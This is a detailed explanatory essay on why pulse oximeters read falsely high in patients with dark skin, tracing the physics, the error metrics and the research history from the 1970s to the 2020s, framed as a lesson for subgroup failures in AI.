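# Why known subgroup failures in deployed technology persist for decades: the pulse oximeter and its lessons for AI

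## How a pulse oximeter works and how its error is measured

A pulse oximeter is a device, usually clipped to a fingertip, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Hospitals adopted it in the 1980s, and doctors and nurses now use it in operating theatres, intensive care, emergency departments and patients' homes. In 1990 the lung specialists Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported that the device was much less accurate in Black patients than in white ones. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (2022), Tobin and Jubran wrote that they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to build a corrected calculation into its product.

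The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, proposed stricter testing of pulse oximeters in January 2025, but its *Pulse Oximeters* web page still listed the proposal as a draft in mid-2026. In July 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reported that Philips could now sell a sensor in the United States that the company promoted for accuracy across skin tones.

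The oximeter's fault is a subgroup failure, in which a technology works acceptably on average but markedly worse for an identifiable group of people. Auditors have found subgroup failures in face recognition, speech recognition and other AI systems since 2018, and the oximeter's long history shows what can happen after someone finds one. The error starts in one step of the calculation that turns light into a number, so this section explains how that calculation works.

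### From light to a number

Haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, changes colour when it picks oxygen up. Doctors want to know the share of it that is carrying oxygen in the arteries. When a laboratory measures that share in a sample of arterial blood, the result is called SaO2:

SaO2 = oxygenated haemoglobin ÷ (oxygenated + deoxygenated haemoglobin)

Taking a blood sample from an artery requires a needle, which often hurts, and the result shows oxygen saturation only at that moment. The oximeter gives a continuous estimate, called SpO2, without a needle.

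*A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues, 2023) describes how the device works. Two light-emitting diodes (LEDs) shine into the finger, one red, at a wavelength of about 660 nanometres, and one infrared, at about 940. Deoxygenated haemoglobin absorbs far more red light than oxygenated haemoglobin does, but the two differ much less in how much infrared they absorb. A detector on the far side of the finger measures the light that gets through. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light reaching the detector dips slightly and then recovers. Skin, bone and venous blood absorb a nearly constant amount. The signal at each wavelength therefore has a small pulsing part, due to arterial blood, and a large steady part, due to everything else.

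The device divides the pulsing part by the steady part at each wavelength, and then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

When oxygen falls, arterial blood absorbs more red light, the red pulse grows and R rises.

Calculating SaO2 directly from R with the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens exponentially as it passes through an absorbing material, would require the distances that red and infrared light travel inside the finger. Nobody knows those distances for a given patient, because tissue scatters light, so manufacturers relate R to SaO2 by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with more and more nitrogen in it, which lowers their blood oxygen in steps. At each step the researchers record R and draw arterial blood through a catheter in the wrist to measure SaO2. They then fit a curve to the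 pairs of values and store it in the device. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024) notes that the curve depends on the device. In its simplest form it is a straight line, SpO2 = C1 − C2 × R, where C1 and C2 are the constants that best fit the volunteers' data.

Suppose the fit gives C1 = 110 and C2 = 25. An R of 0.72 then produces a reading of 92%, and an R of 0.60 produces 95%. Anything that lowers R without changing the blood makes the patient look better oxygenated.

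The stored curve relies on two assumptions. The first is that the relation between R and SaO2 is the same in every patient as it was in the volunteers. The second is that the curve can be extended to very sick patients, whose oxygen may fall below the levels tested. Researchers can lower a volunteer's oxygen only so far, and Aoki, Barrant and colleagues point out in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* (2023) that manufacturers usually extrapolate the curve below that point. Outsiders cannot easily check either assumption because the software is a trade secret.

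### Why pigment should cancel out, and why it does not

In theory, skin colour should not affect the reading, because melanin, the pigment in skin, does not pulse. Suppose a pale finger lets through 100 units of red light, of which 2 vary with the heartbeat. Darker skin that blocks half of this light lets through 50 units, of which 1 varies. The varying share is 2% in both fingers, and R stays the same.

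This argument holds for light of a single wavelength, but LEDs emit a range of wavelengths. *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement* (Blaney and Fantini, 2026) puts the spread of oximeter LEDs at roughly 20 to 50 nanometres, measured at half the peak brightness. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that range more strongly, so the red light that emerges from dark skin has a longer average wavelength than the light that went in. Around 660 nanometres, the absorption of deoxygenated haemoglobin drops steeply as wavelength increases, so the same blood absorbs less of the light that reaches it. The red pulse therefore shrinks relative to the steady part of the signal, which lowers R and makes the SpO2 reading too high. The infrared LED's light may shift as well, but this has little effect because the absorption curves are fairly flat at those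 wavelengths.

The algebra shows the same thing. Pigment multiplies both parts of the signal by a factor T, which cancels at a single wavelength when the device divides one part by the other. Across a band, T varies with wavelength, and the detector adds all the wavelengths together before the division, so T no longer cancels. Because the shift matters mainly for deoxygenated haemoglobin, the error is small when oxygen saturation is high and grows as it falls.

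Rea and Bierman (2023) proposed this explanation in *Light source spectra are the likely cause of systematic bias*. Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) tested it with nail polish in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. They chose a polish that, like melanin, absorbs short red wavelengths more than long ones, and found that a coated glass slide shifted the centre of a red LED's light by about 7 nanometres. Then they pumped human blood through artificial fingers at eight oxygen levels and took readings through a clear slide and a coated one. Through the coated slide, a conventional Masimo oximeter read too high, and the error grew as oxygen fell. A prototype with lasers, whose red light spans less than a nanometre, showed no shift in its readings. The bench test is good evidence for the mechanism because only the slide changed, but it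 cannot show how large the effect is in living skin.

If the explanation is right, it also affects the choice of remedy. Tobin and Jubran blamed calibration on mostly white volunteers and recommended that manufacturers collect data from Black patients. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) estimate that about 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin. But they argue that changing the mix would only change who gets the wrong reading, because a curve fitted mostly to dark-skinned volunteers would read too low in pale patients. A separate curve for each skin tone would avoid this problem but require measuring every patient's skin. Blaney and Fantini prefer lasers for this reason, though lasers have other problems, including the need to keep a concentrated beam from heating the skin.

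It is less clear how much of the error in real patients comes from the LEDs. Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou (2024), in *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions*, simulated light passing through a model finger and got different calibration curves for different skin tones even without any spread of wavelengths. Blaney and Fantini used another model and found that the curves differed with LEDs but matched with lasers. They suggest that the two teams' modelling choices may explain the disagreement, or that two real effects add up. For instance, melanin may change how far each colour of light travels through the tissue, a distance the stored curve treats as fixed.

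In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) placed sensors on dark and pale skin of the same pigs and lowered the animals' oxygen to about 70%. The red pulse responded less to the fall under dark skin, while the infrared pulse behaved much the same under both. This fits the explanation based on the spread of LED wavelengths, but all the sensors used LEDs, so the experiment could not separate that effect from other effects of pigment. It also involved only two pigs, and the team could not rule out a role for differences in blood supply.

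It is also unclear how much weak blood flow contributes to the error. The pulsing part makes up only 2 to 5% of the total absorption even in good conditions, and it shrinks when a patient is cold, has lost blood or has low blood pressure. Melanin weakens the signal further, and Bickler and Tremper (2022) describe the two losses as compounding each other. According to JournalFeed's *Pulse Oximetry’s Color Bias*, a summary of a 2024 study by Gudelunas and colleagues, a Masimo oximeter missed low oxygen in 30.2% of dark-skinned volunteers with weak flow and a Nellcor device in 7.9%. With stronger flow, both devices' miss rates resembled those in lighter skin. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) records that an expert panel in 2022 thought weak flow and other factors explained some of the difference between patients with dark and light skin, but did not say how much. Lasers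 would not necessarily fix the errors caused by weak flow, because a faint signal is noisy whatever the light source.

### Putting a figure on the error

Researchers compare each SpO2 reading with an SaO2 measurement taken at the same moment. The average of SpO2 minus SaO2 is the device's bias, in the statistical sense of the word. A positive bias makes patients look healthier than they are. Differential bias is the difference in a device's bias between people with dark and light skin.

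Individual readings also scatter around the average error, and the standard deviation measures how widely. Manufacturers and regulators combine the two in a single figure, Arms, the root mean square error. Take each error, square it, average the squares over all readings and take the square root. The result obeys a simple rule:

Arms² = bias² + variance

where variance is the standard deviation squared. An oximeter passes or fails on Arms. The rule means that very different faults can earn the same score: a bias of 2 points with a standard deviation of 2 gives an Arms of about 2.8, and so does a bias of zero with a standard deviation of 2.8. The first device misleads in a consistent direction, while the second errs equally often both ways.

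In a trial by Pologe and colleagues, nine volunteers with dark skin and nine with light skin wore two conventional oximeters and the laser prototype while their oxygen levels fell in steps. All figures are in percentage points.

| Device | Bias, dark skin | Bias, light skin | Differential bias | Arms, dark skin | Arms, light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | 3.07 | 2.27 | 0.80 | 4.10 | 3.42 |
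| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | 3.25 | 1.03 | 2.22 | 3.96 | 2.33 |
| Zynex prototype (laser) | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 1.67 | 2.08 |

The two LED devices had about the same error in dark skin, but the Medtronic had almost three times the differential bias because the Masimo also read high in light skin. Bias accounts for about two-thirds of the Medtronic's squared error in the dark-skinned group and a fifth in the light-skinned group. The laser figures warrant some caution because the trial was small and four of its five authors worked for Zynex. The analysis also included only readings taken with a reasonably strong pulse, so it doesn't show how the devices perform when blood flow is weak.

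Arms can also miss differences that matter to patients. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models on 903 patients in English intensive care units. At the same SaO2, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in dark skin than in light skin, but Arms did not vary clearly with skin tone. This was because Arms mostly reflected scatter, and because all five models tended to read too low when oxygen was high, so the upward shift from pigment made those readings more accurate.

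An error of a point or two can change a patient's care when decisions depend on a threshold. The National Health Service in England lent oximeters to people ill with Covid-19 at home and told them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Under this guidance, a patient whose SaO2 is 92% should go to an emergency department, but a device that reads 3 points too high would show 95%, and the patient would stay at home without calling anyone. The same error can also affect who gets treatment for a chronic illness. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, requires a saturation below 88% to qualify for home oxygen on the basis of saturation, and it accepts an oximeter reading as proof. A patient with a true value of 86% and a reading of 89% would not qualify.

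Doctors call the most dangerous kind of miss occult hypoxemia, in which SaO2 is below 88% but the oximeter shows a reassuring 92% or more. Below 88%, a further small loss can sharply reduce the oxygen reaching the tissues. Such a miss takes an error of more than 4 points, which is larger than the average bias of any device in the table, so scatter matters as well as bias. Benner and colleagues calculated the probability of a miss from the pooled results of earlier studies, which gave a bias of 1.16 points and a standard deviation of 4.48 for Black patients, against 0.44 and 3.80 for white patients. If errors follow a bell curve, about 14% of Black patients with a reading of 94% have an SaO2 below 88%, compared with 7% of white patients. Raising only the white patients' bias to 1.16 would increase their figure to about 10%, and the wider scatter among Black patients accounts for the rest of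 the gap.

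## An early oximeter little affected by skin colour, and the devices that replaced it (1974 to 1991)

In October 1976, before pulse oximeters were common in hospitals, engineers at the American electronics company Hewlett-Packard published separate accuracy figures for Black people and everyone else for the company's 47201A oximeter. It measured light through the ear at eight wavelengths. Smaller devices with two wavelengths replaced it during the 1980s, and by 1990 researchers were reporting that these did worse in Black patients. An article in Wired (2021) called the change a "technological loss", and the idea that the industry once had an equitable oximeter and gave it up, which is partly right, has spread since.

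### Eight wavelengths through the ear

People had been trying to measure blood oxygen through the ear since the 1930s. According to *History of blood gas analysis. VI. Oximetry*, Matthes built the first apparatus in Leipzig, and Millikan made a lightweight version during the Second World War to train pilots. These instruments could track changes in one person's oxygen but could not give an absolute value, because skin pigment also absorbed light. Wood later corrected for this by squeezing the blood out of the ear and measuring the pale tissue. Merrick and Hayes (1976), in *Continuous, Non-Invasive Measurements of Arterial Blood Oxygen Levels*, listed the drawbacks of this method: a squeezed ear still holds some blood, its optical properties differ from those of a relaxed ear, and the procedure has to be restarted whenever the earpiece moves.

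Robert Shaw, a doctor in San Francisco, suggested to Hewlett-Packard that measuring at several wavelengths would avoid the squeezing. The company's history, *Playing by Ear*, dates the launch of the resulting oximeter to late 1974.

Inside the 47201A, a lamp shone through a spinning wheel of filters that selected eight wavelengths between 650 and 1,050 nanometres. Optical fibres carried the light to the ear and back. Unlike a pulse oximeter, the 47201A did not use the pulse. A heater in the probe drew extra arterial blood into the ear, and the device measured the absorption of everything there, including pigment. It then separated haemoglobin from the rest by calculation:

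saturation = (A0 + A1 log T1 + … + A8 log T8) ÷ (B0 + B1 log T1 + … + B8 log T8)

T1 is the share of light that gets through the ear at the first wavelength, T2 the share at the second, and so on. Hewlett-Packard found the constants by fitting them to blood samples from volunteers, much as the makers of pulse oximeters later did.

The engineers also made A1 to A8 add up to zero, and B1 to B8 as well. If something dims all eight wavelengths by the same factor, every logarithm falls by the same amount, and the changes cancel. Melanin dims some wavelengths more than others, so this rule alone could not remove its effect. Removing it also required the extra wavelengths, and Merrick and Hayes reported that eight were enough in practice to tell the many substances in the ear apart.

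All this depended on precise filters. At best, suppliers could reasonably offer filters within half a nanometre of the intended wavelength, and even that small a deviation could cause errors as high as 8%. Hewlett-Packard therefore measured every set of filters and adjusted the constants stored in each instrument to match.

### What the 1976 figures show

Merrick and Hayes claimed that the device was accurate "regardless of skin pigmentation". Their evidence was the calibration study, for which Hewlett-Packard had chosen volunteers to represent a broad range of racial characteristics. The volunteers breathed low-oxygen gas mixtures, and 248 of the 724 measurements, about a third, came from Black people. Parkins, in *A choppy history of racial bias in oximetry*, reports this as 248 Black volunteers, but 248 is the number of measurements, and Merrick and Hayes did not say how many people provided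 them.

The table compares the standard deviations they published with the accuracy Hewlett-Packard specified for the product. All values are in percentage points, with the number of measurements in brackets.

| Oxygen saturation | Black volunteers | Other volunteers | Specified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 1.90 (168) | 1.31 (298) | 1.7 |
| 80–90% | 2.22 (46) | 1.72 (82) | 2.0 |
| 70–80% | 2.74 (30) | 2.08 (86) | 2.3 |
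| 60–70% | 2.11 (4) | 1.26 (10) | 2.6 |
| All | 2.08 (248) | 1.55 (476) | |

Readings scattered about a third more widely in Black volunteers. In the top three ranges, which hold nearly all the data, their results fell outside the specification, while the pooled results for all volunteers fell within it. This was a mild subgroup failure, although the device is now remembered as having none.

Merrick and Hayes also left out the bias for each group, which matters most for the later dispute. They gave the scatter, but nobody can calculate from their table how the bias differed between groups. Hewlett-Packard had fitted the constants to these same measurements, so the agreement was bound to look good. The company checked the device separately at several hospitals, and a set of 193 readings from five of them had a standard deviation of 1.68 points, but Merrick and Hayes did not divide those readings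 by race.

In *Ear Oximetry*, outside researchers Saunders, Powles and Rebuck (1976) tested three ear oximeters on 52 people whose oxygen levels they lowered. The 47201A came closest to the blood measurements, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. The researchers described it as "relatively insensitive" to differences in skin pigmentation, which also fits Hewlett-Packard's own table.

### Why two wavelengths won

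The 47201A weighed 16.7 kilograms and cost $8,200. Before using it, a nurse had to rub the patient's ear briskly for about 15 seconds, fit the probe and cover it with a light shield. The instrument needed resetting against its own lamp every few hours. This was acceptable in a sleep laboratory or lung clinic, but less so at every hospital bed. The US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine's *Approaches to Inflight Ear Oximetry* reports that the device worked well in centrifuge experiments, but recommends looking into other technologies for flight, where size, weight and power were tightly restricted.

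The pulse oximeter solved most of these problems. LEDs are tiny, so manufacturers could put the light source and detector in the clip itself and do without the lamp, filter wheel and fibres. In *A New Family of Sensors for Pulse Oximetry* (1997), the Hewlett-Packard engineers Kästle, Noller and colleagues attribute the success of the new devices to their smaller size, lower cost and ease of use. Using the pulse also seemed to correct for skin pigment without extra hardware, so designers saw no reason to add six more wavelengths.

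Two young American companies, Biox and Nellcor, led the change. Wired dates the first US patent on a pulse oximeter to 1980 and credits it to Biox. *Pulse oximeter monitor* (New and Corenman, 1984), a Nellcor patent application first filed in September 1982, describes shining two wavelengths of light through a finger, an ear or the scalp. Nellcor says it launched its first model, the N-100, in the early 1980s.

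Hewlett-Packard had been pursuing a similar idea. In *Multi-wavelength incremental absorbence oximeter*, Nielsen (1979) patented a way to calculate oxygen saturation from the pulsing part of the light at two wavelengths, and assigned the patent to the company. Merrick and Hayes had named Nielsen as the main designer of the electronics in the eight-wavelength 47201A, so at least one of the people who built that device was working on its successor before Biox had its patent.

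Parkins writes that Hewlett-Packard had left oximetry for computers by the 1980s. If it did leave, it was back by 1988. Kästle and colleagues record that it began selling pulse oximetry as part of its patient monitors that year and added new models through the 1990s. Researchers still used the 47201A as a reference for checking the first pulse oximeters. *Evaluation of the Datascope ACCUSAT pulse oximeter in healthy adults* (1988), for example, compared a new device with the 47201A and with 135 blood samples from 15 volunteers of differing skin pigmentation.

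### Calibration data become private

Meir Kryger, who is a sleep specialist at Yale, used the 47201A in the 1970s and called it a "gold standard". Kryger recalls asking the makers of the first pulse oximeters for their calibration data, as doctors then commonly did, and receiving none. Kryger says in the Wired article that the engineers would not share any technical information, including how accurate the devices were in people with dark skin.

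These are one doctor's memories, told about forty years later, and by then Kryger was scientific adviser to BodiMetrics, which sells a competing oximeter. At least one detail looks wrong. Kryger told Parkins that users could calibrate the 47201A with the patient's own blood, but Merrick and Hayes stressed that it came already calibrated and needed no blood sample. Tobin and Jubran support his main point, though, as they also described the software as a trade secret.

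Hewlett-Packard had not been completely open in the 1970s either. Merrick and Hayes printed the equation but not the values of its constants, and the calibration study behind it was still unpublished when they wrote. Still, a buyer could at least see how the device performed in Black volunteers.

Race was one of the few things Merrick and Hayes reported about their volunteers in Hewlett-Packard's company journal in 1976. Twenty-one years later, in the same journal, *Volunteer Study for Sensor Calibration* (1997) described how the company calibrated its two-wavelength sensors. Twelve volunteers wore up to 16 sensors each, and the engineers collected 206 data points for the main adult sensor. The paper covers the gas mixtures, the blood analyser and the statistics in some detail, but does not mention the volunteers' skin colour.

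No US rule required manufacturers to improve on existing oximeters, since regulators cleared most new ones as equivalent to those already on sale. Anyone outside the companies who wanted to know how a pulse oximeter performed on dark skin had to test it on patients and compare its readings with blood samples.

### The first warnings

Several groups tested pulse oximeters against blood measurements in the late 1980s. *Undiagnosed and Undertreated* (Plaisime, 2023) credits Cecil and colleagues with an early finding that the devices were less accurate in patients with darker skin, by a statistically significant margin. Cecil's team had compared a Nellcor N-100 and an Ohmeda 3700, a later model in the Biox line, with 329 blood measurements from 152 people. On average, the Nellcor read 0.59 points too high and the Ohmeda 0.31 points too low. The team called both errors clinically insignificant,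 and a doctor who looked only at the averages would have had little reason to worry about any particular group.

In *Skin color and ear oximetry*, Ries, Prewitt and Johnson (1989) matched the skin of 187 patients to the Munsell system, a standard set of colour samples, and compared two ear oximeters with 655 blood samples. The most obvious problem was that the oximeters often failed on the darkest skin. One gave no reading or warned of a poor signal 18% of the time and the other 15%, compared with 1% in other patients. When they did produce a number, it was only slightly less accurate in darker skin.

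Doctors know to take a blood sample when an oximeter shows no reading, but they have no such prompt when it shows a wrong reading that looks normal. Jubran and Tobin described this second problem in 1990. They studied patients on ventilators, for whom doctors adjust the oxygen according to the oximeter, and asked what SpO2 would keep arterial oxygen pressure above 60 millimetres of mercury. That pressure usually corresponds to an SaO2 of about 90%. Aiming for an SpO2 of 92% was enough in 91.7% of white patients but in only 50% of Black patients.

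The bias and the standard deviation were each around 2 points in white patients and more than 3 in Black patients. Combined by the formula for Arms, they give about 2.8 points for white patients and over 4.2 for Black patients. Jubran and Tobin's explanation, that the calibration volunteers were mostly white, was a reasonable guess, but they could not check it because they had no access to the data.

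By the end of 1990, a doctor who followed the journals could have known that pulse oximeters were less reliable in Black patients, and that a common oxygen saturation target was unsafe for half of the Black patients in one study. None of the three studies could show whether the older design would have done better, because none had tested both kinds of device on the same people.

### Old and new devices on the same men

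Zeballos and Weisman made that comparison in *Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991). Thirty-three young Black men pedalled exercise bikes while wearing a Hewlett-Packard 47201A and a Biox IIA, a two-wavelength ear oximeter. They breathed gas that simulated sea level or high altitude, and the researchers drew arterial blood at the same time. The biases below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

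| Simulated altitude | Men | SaO2 | Bias, Hewlett-Packard | Bias, Biox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 33 | above 96% | −0.4 ± 0.3 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |
| 2,300 m | 11 | 89–94% | −0.8 ± 0.5 | 3.5 ± 0.9 |
| 4,000 m | 22 | 75–84% | −4.8 ± 1.6 | 9.8 ± 1.8 |

The older device was clearly more accurate in these men, and the gap was widest when their oxygen was lowest. Its readings also correlated more closely with the blood measurements (0.94, against 0.80 for the Biox). With the average errors at 4,000 metres, a man whose SaO2 was 83% would have shown 78% on the Hewlett-Packard and 93% on the Biox. The Hewlett-Packard reading would have exaggerated the problem and might have led to unnecessary oxygen, while the Biox reading would have hidden it, a failure known as occult hypoxemia.

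This is the best evidence for the claim that a fairer design was lost, but it does not show that the 47201A was free of racial bias. Zeballos and Weisman tested no white men, so they could not measure whether either device's error differed by race. They compared their results with earlier ones in white people and concluded that the Hewlett-Packard's low readings and the Biox's high readings were both further off in Black people. *The accuracy of the Hewlett-Packard 47201A ear oximeter below 50% saturation* (1982) had already reported that the device was accurate to within 5 points above 50% saturation but increasingly underestimated lower levels, and had offered doctors a correction.

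The experiment also cannot show that using eight wavelengths caused the difference in results, because the two devices had different light sources and calibration, and only one relied on the pulse. The Biox IIA was an early model, so its results may be a poor guide to the finger devices that hospitals later bought. Healthy young men exercising hard also differ greatly from patients in intensive care. Separating the effect of pigment from these other factors required controlled experiments on people with dark and light skin, which came later.

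The cultural anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas has pointed out that Hewlett-Packard's openness about race followed the civil rights movement, and that the secrecy of the 1980s coincided with a wider turn towards privatisation. These political changes may have influenced the industry, but the new devices' lower weight and price are enough to explain why hospitals preferred them, and Kryger regards the neglect of dark skin as unintentional. For most patients, the alternative to a pulse oximeter was a blood sample every few hours, not a 47201A, and there was no warning if their oxygen fell between samples. A Black patient could well have been safer with a biased pulse oximeter than without one, but still less safe than a white patient using the same device.

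Even without the older device's filter wheel and sixteen-kilogram box, manufacturers could easily have kept the practice of recruiting Black volunteers and publishing their results. This would not have corrected the readings if Benner and colleagues are right that a single curve cannot suit every skin tone, but it would have let hospitals see the error before they bought the devices.

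## Strong laboratory evidence with little effect (1992 to 2012)

By 1992 several researchers had reported anecdotal evidence that pulse oximeters read 3 to 5 percentage points too high in Black patients. John Severinghaus, who founded a laboratory for low-oxygen research at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reviewed these reports that year with a colleague. In 2005 his laboratory tested three current oximeters in a controlled experiment on people with dark and light skin. All three read too high in the dark-skinned group when blood oxygen was low. Doctors and manufacturers mostly carried on as before until 2020.

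### Bedside studies that found no effect

Intensive care staff at Baragwanath Hospital in Johannesburg routinely used pulse oximeters on Black patients and wanted to know whether to trust the readings. Bothma, Joynt and colleagues (1996) thought earlier studies had included too few Black patients to support any conclusion, so they tested three oximeters on 100 Black patients in *Accuracy of pulse oximetry in pigmented patients*. They also measured skin colour with an instrument that records how much light the skin reflects. Martin, Johns and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 studies in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation of arterial* and found no other that had measured skin colour as objectively.

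The average errors ranged from −1.0 to 1.2 points, depending on the probe, and Bothma and colleagues concluded that pigment did not harm accuracy. But their patients were fairly stable, with a median SaO2 of 96% and only five blood samples below 92%, and none were light-skinned, so there was no comparison group. The team acknowledged having too few low readings to draw firm conclusions about them and called for a similar study at lower saturations, but left this caveat out of their conclusion.

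In *Effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry accuracy in the emergency department*, Adler, Hughes and colleagues (1998) used colour swatches to sort 284 patients into light, intermediate and dark groups. A Nellcor oximeter's average error did not differ between the groups. Staff reported a poor signal in 32% of the dark-skinned patients and 11% of the others, but the team judged this clinically unimportant.

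Neither result rules out an error that grows as oxygen falls, because an average over all patients can hide a problem in the few with low oxygen. The studies were also small for the job. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in bias of d points, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many patients in each group:

n = 7.85 × (SD1² + SD2²) ÷ d²

SD1 and SD2 are the standard deviations of the errors in the two groups. With the pooled figures for Black and white patients that Benner and colleagues later used, about 520 patients are needed per group. Adler and colleagues had 284 patients across three groups. More carefully timed readings scatter less, so fewer patients would be enough, but a study of this size could easily have missed a real difference.

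The available reviews gave doctors little cause for alarm. *Potential errors in pulse oximetry. III* (Ralston, Webb and Runciman, 1991) described the effect of skin pigment as "a slight decrease in accuracy" and warned that nail polish could make readings up to 6% too low. In *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation by levels of skin pigmentation* (2022), Shi, Goodall and colleagues found only one earlier systematic review on the subject, a 1995 review that included three studies of pigment.

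### The experiments of 2005 and 2007

Over years of testing oximeters at very low saturations, the UCSF laboratory had occasionally seen unusually high readings in some but not all volunteers with very dark skin. *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus, 2005) tested whether skin colour was the reason.

They recruited eleven volunteers with dark skin and ten with light skin, who breathed a mixture of air, nitrogen and carbon dioxide through a mouthpiece. A computer estimated each volunteer's SaO2 breath by breath from the exhaled gases, and an operator adjusted the mixture to hold SaO2 steady for two or three minutes at a time, at levels between 60 and 100%. The researchers compared the oximeter readings with arterial blood samples. Holding SaO2 steady largely removed a source of error found in hospitals, where a patient's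 oxygen can change between the reading and the blood sample.

The table gives the results for the dark-skinned volunteers, averaged over the three oximeters: a Nellcor N-595, a Novametrix 513 and a Nonin Onyx. The last column combines the bias and standard deviation using the formula for Arms. All errors are in percentage points.

| SaO2 | Bias | Standard deviation | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 0.17 | 1.29 | 1.3 |
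| 80–90% | 0.93 | 1.64 | 1.9 |
| 70–80% | 2.01 | 2.30 | 3.1 |
| 60–70% | 3.56 | 2.45 | 4.3 |

In the light-skinned volunteers, the bias at 60 to 70% was only 0.37 points. Readings did not scatter more widely in the dark-skinned volunteers, so the error was a consistent shift. The experiment also helps explain the Johannesburg result, because nearly all of Bothma's patients had an SaO2 above 90%, where the UCSF team also found almost no average error.

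The gap between dark and light skin varied by brand. At saturations of 60 to 70%, it was 2.35 points for the Nonin, 3.38 for the Novametrix and 4.30 for the Nellcor. The gap was statistically significant only below 70% for the Nonin, below 90% for the Novametrix and at every level for the Nellcor. The Nellcor result mattered most for ordinary care, because doctors make many decisions about oxygen at readings around 90%. It was easy to overlook because the paper had "low saturation" in its title and its main finding came from a range that few patients reach.

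Bickler and colleagues noted that the FDA required an Arms below 3 points for SaO2 between 70 and 100%, which excluded the range with the largest error. If the three remaining ranges count equally, the figures in the table give an Arms of about 2.2 points. An oximeter with these errors could therefore have passed even if every volunteer had dark skin. The Nellcor alone would probably have scored worse, and averaging three devices may hide some of the scatter.

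Bickler and colleagues worried that including dark-skinned volunteers might raise a device's Arms enough for the FDA to reject it. The agency had recently suggested including a range of skin colours but had set no number. Under such a rule, a manufacturer that recruited more dark-skinned volunteers risked a worse score and gained nothing. The researchers wanted warning labels, possibly with correction factors, if other oximeters turned out to have the same bias.

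Feiner, Severinghaus and Bickler (2007), in *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation*, repeated the experiment with 36 volunteers, 17 of them women, and compared reusable clips with disposable adhesive sensors. These are the average biases they reported at an SaO2 of 70 to 80%, in percentage points:

| Oximeter | Clip | Adhesive sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Masimo Radical | 2.61 | −1.58 |
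| Nellcor N-595 | 2.59 | 3.60 |
| Nonin 9700 | −0.60 | 2.43 |

At low saturations, oximeters again read higher in volunteers with dark skin, especially with adhesive sensors. Different instruments' readings in these volunteers differed by up to 10 percentage points. Women's readings were also more biased than men's, possibly because women tend to have less haemoglobin.

These results suggested that a simple correction factor would not work. Changing the sensor on a Masimo monitor moved the average error by more than 4 points and reversed its direction, so subtracting a fixed amount from every dark-skinned patient's reading would have made some readings less accurate. Labels would have needed separately measured figures for each combination of monitor and sensor.

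### No warning at the bedside

A falsely high reading looks the same as an accurate one. The doctor can look for cyanosis, the bluish tint that skin takes on when oxygen is low, but this is a poor check. Bickler and Tremper describe a study from the 1940s in which clinicians could not reliably see cyanosis until saturation fell below 80%, even though the volunteers were white and the light was good. The tint is harder to see in dark skin.

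The other check is an arterial blood test. Outside intensive care, doctors order one mainly when they already doubt the reading, so a patient with a falsely reassuring reading often never has the test that would reveal the error. *An essential medical device fails people of color* (Purtill, 2024) describes a case in which the doctor did doubt the reading. Noha Aboelata, a family doctor in Oakland, California, thought a Black patient's reading "just looked too good" for how ill he seemed. She sent him to hospital for a blood test, which showed that his oxygen was low enough to qualify him for treatment at home.

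Aboelata thought back to this patient after reading a hospital study of Black and white patients in December 2020, and began to wonder whom else she had missed. One wrong reading can have many causes, including cold hands and a badly placed probe, and does not reveal a pattern by race.

Intensive care units take blood samples often, so their records held many pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 values. But staff used these values to treat one patient at a time, and the gap between the two varied so much from pair to pair that nobody would notice an average shift of a point or two. Adverse-event reports to the FDA were no better as a warning. The agency received 11,713 about pulse oximeters between January 2000 and August 2022, and classed only 99 of them as related to inaccurate readings.

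### Doctors who did not know, and doctors who thought it was over

The published studies could have made up for the missing signal if doctors had known about them. Michael Sjoding, a lung specialist at the University of Michigan who led the 2020 study, told Purtill that he had been shocked to discover "this whole literature". The divide between specialties is at most part of the explanation. The UCSF papers appeared in anaesthesia journals, but Jubran and Tobin published their 1990 study in *Chest*, a journal for lung specialists, and it had still fallen out of circulation thirty years later.

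Anaesthetists seem to have been better informed. *Does the color of skin affect pulse* (2025), a newsletter for them, called the error "settled science", particularly at saturations below 80%, and suggested that it was a standard question in American board examinations. A doctor who had learned this for an exam could still see no reason to act on it at a reading of 93%.

Others had heard of the problem and assumed that it had gone away. Soon after the 2020 study, a blogger on EMCrit, a critical-care site, wrote of having been "vaguely aware" of the issue but thinking it was a fault of older oximeters. This was a natural assumption about electronics. Within a few years of a result's publication, manufacturers were selling other models, and nobody was required to repeat the test on those and publish the results. Yet the basic design had hardly changed. Bickler and Tremper consider today's device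 largely the same as those of the 1980s.

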